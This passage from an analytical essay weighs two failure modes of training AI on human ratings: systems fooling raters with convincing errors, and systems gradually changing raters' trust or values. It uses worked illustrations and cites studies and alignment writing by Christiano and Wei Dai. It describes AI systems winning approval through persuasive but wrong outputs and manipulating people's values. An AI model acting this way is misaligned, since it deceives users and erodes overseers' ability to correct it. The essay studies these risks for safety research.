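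The third step has a bigger problem. In the same experiments, trust began high and fell when people learned of mistakes, so the adviser did not need to build it. A defender of the argument could reply that people arrive with trust formed elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults report using AI daily. If so, AI has already changed raters, but a developer's training would have less of an effect to reinforce, because a system can't earn reward for trust that a competitor's product created.

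Studies over longer periods disagree about whether trust in AI grows. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3 percent of students trusted a coding assistant more after first using it, and 16.9 percent trusted it less. With extended use, the balance shifted toward falling trust. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable but also became more selective. They used it where it seemed dependable and legitimate, and held back where it put their data at risk. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a study in which experts' trust grew even though they recognized the AI's imperfections. It also notes that most experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether an effect persists.

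Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would follow only if the accumulated shift were large compared with the effect of the output the rater is looking at. If the developer trains on comparisons, the shift would also have to favor some outputs over others.

### Illustration 1: a jump of 20 points against a drift of 0.2

Suppose a new version of a system learns a trick that adds 20 undeserved points, on a 100-point scale, the first time anyone rates it. Suppose also that each session makes a rater 0.2 points more generous. After 100 sessions, or a little over three months for a daily user, the rater's drift also adds 20 points. From then on, the change in the rater inflates the score more than the trick does.

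A drift of this size is plausible. In the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of the more formal chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session. But ratings of the warmer ones fell about as fast, so repeated use doesn't reliably make people more generous. The students' trust fell with extended use, and participants in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, who got no feedback, showed no trend across conversations. Both results also contradict the assumption that drift accumulates steadily. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument moved political views by only about 1 percentage point. The rising ratings in Akbulut and colleagues' study fit the assumption better, but they cover only five days.

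The illustration also assumes that no part of the shift wears off. If a fraction f of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, the total approaches 0.2/f and stops growing:

| Share that fades between sessions | Total the drift approaches | Sessions needed to reach 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 100 |
| 0.5 percent | 40 points | 139 |
| 1 percent | 20 points | Never quite reaches it |
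| 3 percent | 6.7 points | Never |

A fade of 1 percent is therefore enough to keep the change in a rater from ever exceeding the effect of the trick. The earlier persuasion study with GPT-4o found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the effect fades at a constant rate, it loses about 3 percent a day, and a daily user's drift would level off at 6 or 7 points. But the part that lasts a month may be permanent, and if 40 percent of each shift stayed while the rest wore off quickly, the drift would reach 20 points after about 250 sessions. Nobody has followed raters long enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

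The 20 points may not last either, because raters may discover the trick or the developer may remove it. The next version may then learn another trick.

### The argument that fooling keeps its lead

Many annotators work through a batch and never see the system again, so they have little time to change. But a trick that exploits a mistake shared by 10,000 raters can work on each of them at the first rating. Changing the raters themselves by the same amount, at 0.2 points per session, would take 100 sessions each, or a million in total.

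Reward models add to this advantage. A reward model can learn the raters' shared mistake once and apply it to every response in training, and it doesn't become more lenient as it scores more responses. The small effect of covert argument in the eight-week experiment also suggests this advantage.

This argument is strong for annotators but weaker for users, who may return to the same chatbot every day. And if millions of people get used to one product's style, recruiting new raters from among them won't restore the old standard.

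Counting the shares separately can also hide how one failure leads to the other. In the earlier signal detection example, a rater with a sensitivity of 1 accepted 31 percent of wrong outputs with an unbiased threshold and 69 percent with a lenient one. If using the system made the rater lenient, that change caused the extra 38 points, but in a list of wrong answers that raters approved, the additional approvals would look just like fooling.

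Raters might also lose skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance* cites evidence that AI support can improve people's performance while making them worse at judging their own accuracy, and asks what happens to professionals' judgment over months of AI support. If raters' judgment declines while models improve, the competence gap will widen faster, and outputs will fool raters more often even without becoming more deceptive.

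### Illustration 2: fewer errors, each harder to catch

A growing competence gap doesn't have to mean more accepted errors. Suppose a stronger system is right much more often, but its mistakes are much more convincing:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accept | 30% | 80% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all outputs | 12% | 4% |
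| Rejected errors, as a share of all outputs | 28% | 1% |

A user who picks an output at random is much safer with the stronger system, but the raters contribute little to that safety. They stopped 28 errors per hundred outputs from the weaker system and stop only one per hundred from the stronger system. If they approved everything from the stronger system, 5 errors per hundred outputs would get through instead of 4.

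This leaves users dependent on the system's accuracy. If accuracy fell back to 60 percent on a new kind of task and raters still accepted 80 percent of wrong outputs, accepted errors would make up 32 percent of all outputs, far more than with the weaker system.

Greater volume can also cancel the gain. If people use the stronger system three times as much, the number of accepted errors returns to what it was. In a similar example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so the agency approves 50% more harmful applications. The paper also notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as AI gets more accurate.

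When errors are rare, checking may take more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers of short financial briefs. It counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile only when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5 percent. Reviewers told the true error rate checked more as the rate rose, but not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted.

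The experiment gives no direct evidence about people, but the same calculation applies to a person facing the same trade-off. At the weaker system's error rate of 40 percent, a full check is easily justified. At 5 percent it is marginal, and at 4 percent a sensible rater would stop checking. Raters who stop for this reason aren't being careless, but they will miss the convincing errors that remain.

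The rise from 30 to 80 percent acceptance also doesn't show which failure occurred. The new errors may be harder to see, or the raters may have stopped checking because the system is usually right. Mixing in some of the weaker system's errors would help distinguish the two, since raters would still accept about 30 percent of those errors if only the outputs had changed, but far more if they had stopped checking.

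### Whether people could still correct the score

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who led the early experiments on human feedback, described a future in which people gradually lose the ability to correct their measures. He starts from the difference between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, but trial and error can't show in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

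Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favor goals that are easy to measure. Law enforcement might eventually lower complaints and make people feel safer by creating a false sense of security and hiding its failures, which would fool the public. Legislation could seem to help because it weakens people's ability to notice problems and gives them ever more convincing accounts of where the world is going, which is closer to changing people than fooling them.

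At first, people can notice a bad measure and improve it, as the researchers did when they added depth cues to the video of the robot claw. *What failure looks like* predicts that this job will eventually become too hard for human reasoning. People would then need automated help, which they would also have to choose by some measurable result. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really would be getting richer for a while.

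This is a scenario, not a measurement, and critics have questioned several of its steps. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, one critic argues that bad measures end up hurting those who rely on them. For example, a company that pursues short-term customer retention loses its customers in the long term. The pressure toward easy measures is worse when success depends on someone's opinion, such as a politician's. Human ratings are an example, since a chatbot can get a high score whether or not its advice works.

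The critic also suggests that developers could train systems to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then use them on tasks where feedback is slow. People can learn a sophisticated goal from verbal instructions, so perhaps AI systems could too. Christiano replies that a system may well learn to plan further ahead while still pursuing goals people can measure instead of ones they can't. It could become very good at winning approval over ten years instead of ten minutes.

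Finally, the critic asks why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace the faulty systems later. Christiano answers that they might run out of time, because change is speeding up and serious investment may come late. They might also become unable to perceive what is happening or act on it. But Christiano thinks techniques for pursuing goals people can't easily measure will most likely succeed, and the post describes what happens if they don't.

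The exchange suggests that how easily rating errors can be corrected depends less on whether raters were fooled or changed than on whether anyone can still notice the errors. A fooled rater can learn the truth from an answer key if someone can produce a reliable one. A developer can detect a changed rater by comparing new scores with old ones, but this works only if someone remembers why the old scores were better.

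### Where the two failures merge

When raters score moral advice or say what kind of future they want, the only standard, even in principle, may be their own considered judgment. It is then hard to tell whether a rater has been fooled or changed.

Suppose the chatbot in the first example gives moral advice, and nothing outside its users' values makes one answer better than another. By the users' original values, the answers improved by 1.2 points, and the other 0.8 points of the rise come from change in those values. By their later values, the answers improved by 2.4 points, and the users had been too generous about the old ones. Neither calculation includes any fooling, because both use the users' own judgment, earlier or later, as the standard.

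Wei Dai, whose posts from December 2018 appear in the LessWrong index *Human-AI Safety*, compared human values to machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make them fail. Dai saw no reason to assume that human values are different. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what people like best could end up searching for adversarial examples to their values, and might produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. A person who accepts the argument approves a bad output and adopts a new standard at the same time.

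People reach conclusions that they later reject on reflection, which counts against the objection that they may not be able to approve of something mistakenly if it fits their values. Careful reasoning and gut reactions also often conflict, and that conflict can make someone stop before acting on a clever argument for something terrible. Dai doubted that this safeguard would hold against a much stronger search for persuasive arguments.

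Dai also thought that manipulating people would be easier than defending them against manipulation. A manipulator can easily check whether a person has accepted the new values. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, which is much harder. Cutting people off from outside influence would protect them, but it would also stop them from learning.

The newsletter response *One particular way that "aligned" AI systems could make things work* treats deliberate manipulation as one of many ways competing AI systems could do harm, even if each is aligned with its owner. For accidental corruption, it suggests that people might need to be more cautious for longer and have more moral humility. It also discusses using the judgments of idealized people, who think in safe surroundings. In principle, those judgments would restore the difference between fooling a rater and changing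 one. A rater would be fooled if they approved something their idealized self would reject, and changed if their standards moved away from that self's. But nobody can ask the idealized person, and a prediction of their answer could be wrong.

*How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a later reply, adds that it will become increasingly hard to work out what people would have valued without AI. That would make it harder to find a comparison group for measuring influence. The reply also points out that the same change in values can count as corruption or improvement, depending on the ethical system.

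Carroll and colleagues face a similar problem with normative ambiguity, where a person's possible future selves disagree about which policy is best. They are cautiously optimistic that an AI system might help people in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should decide, because people usually manage to do this for each other. Their optimism seems right for ordinary cases such as teaching or encouragement, where customs already exist, but less justified for moral arguments that nobody has met before.

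The two failures also merge less completely than the example suggests, because most moral questions include factual ones. If a rater accepts an invented crime rate in an argument about prisons, the rater has been fooled about that number, and anyone with the real figure can show it. The two failures merge only in the part of the question that remains once all the facts are right.

### When each failure leads

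Four conditions matter most:

| Condition | Fooling has the advantage when | Changing has the advantage when |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | Each rater sees the system briefly | The same people return for months |
| Delay of feedback | The truth arrives soon after the score | The truth takes months to arrive, or never does |
| Checkability | A standard exists, but the rater can't apply it in time | The rater's own judgment is the standard |
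| Training horizon | Each rating counts only toward its own output | Later ratings or visits count toward earlier outputs |

Learning the truth before giving a score protects the rater against being fooled. If the rater learns it the next day, the undeserved score stands, but the rater will probably be warier next time, so unearned trust can't build up. If the rater never learns it, they can keep being fooled and their unearned trust can keep growing. However, in experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback did not become more trusting from one conversation to the next, so a long delay doesn't change raters by itself.

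The training horizon may explain why the evidence on gradual change is so inconsistent. The studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues did not reward outputs for making people rate more generously, so repeated use could raise ratings, lower them or leave them unchanged. The findings against steady accumulation are therefore weaker evidence about a system whose developer trains it on ratings the same person gives weeks later.

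The conditions also work together. A contractor who grades proofs for a week, with each grade counting only toward one proof, is much more likely to be fooled than to be changed in a way that training rewards. Such change is most likely in someone who talks to a companion app every night about how to live, if the developer keeps the versions that bring people back.
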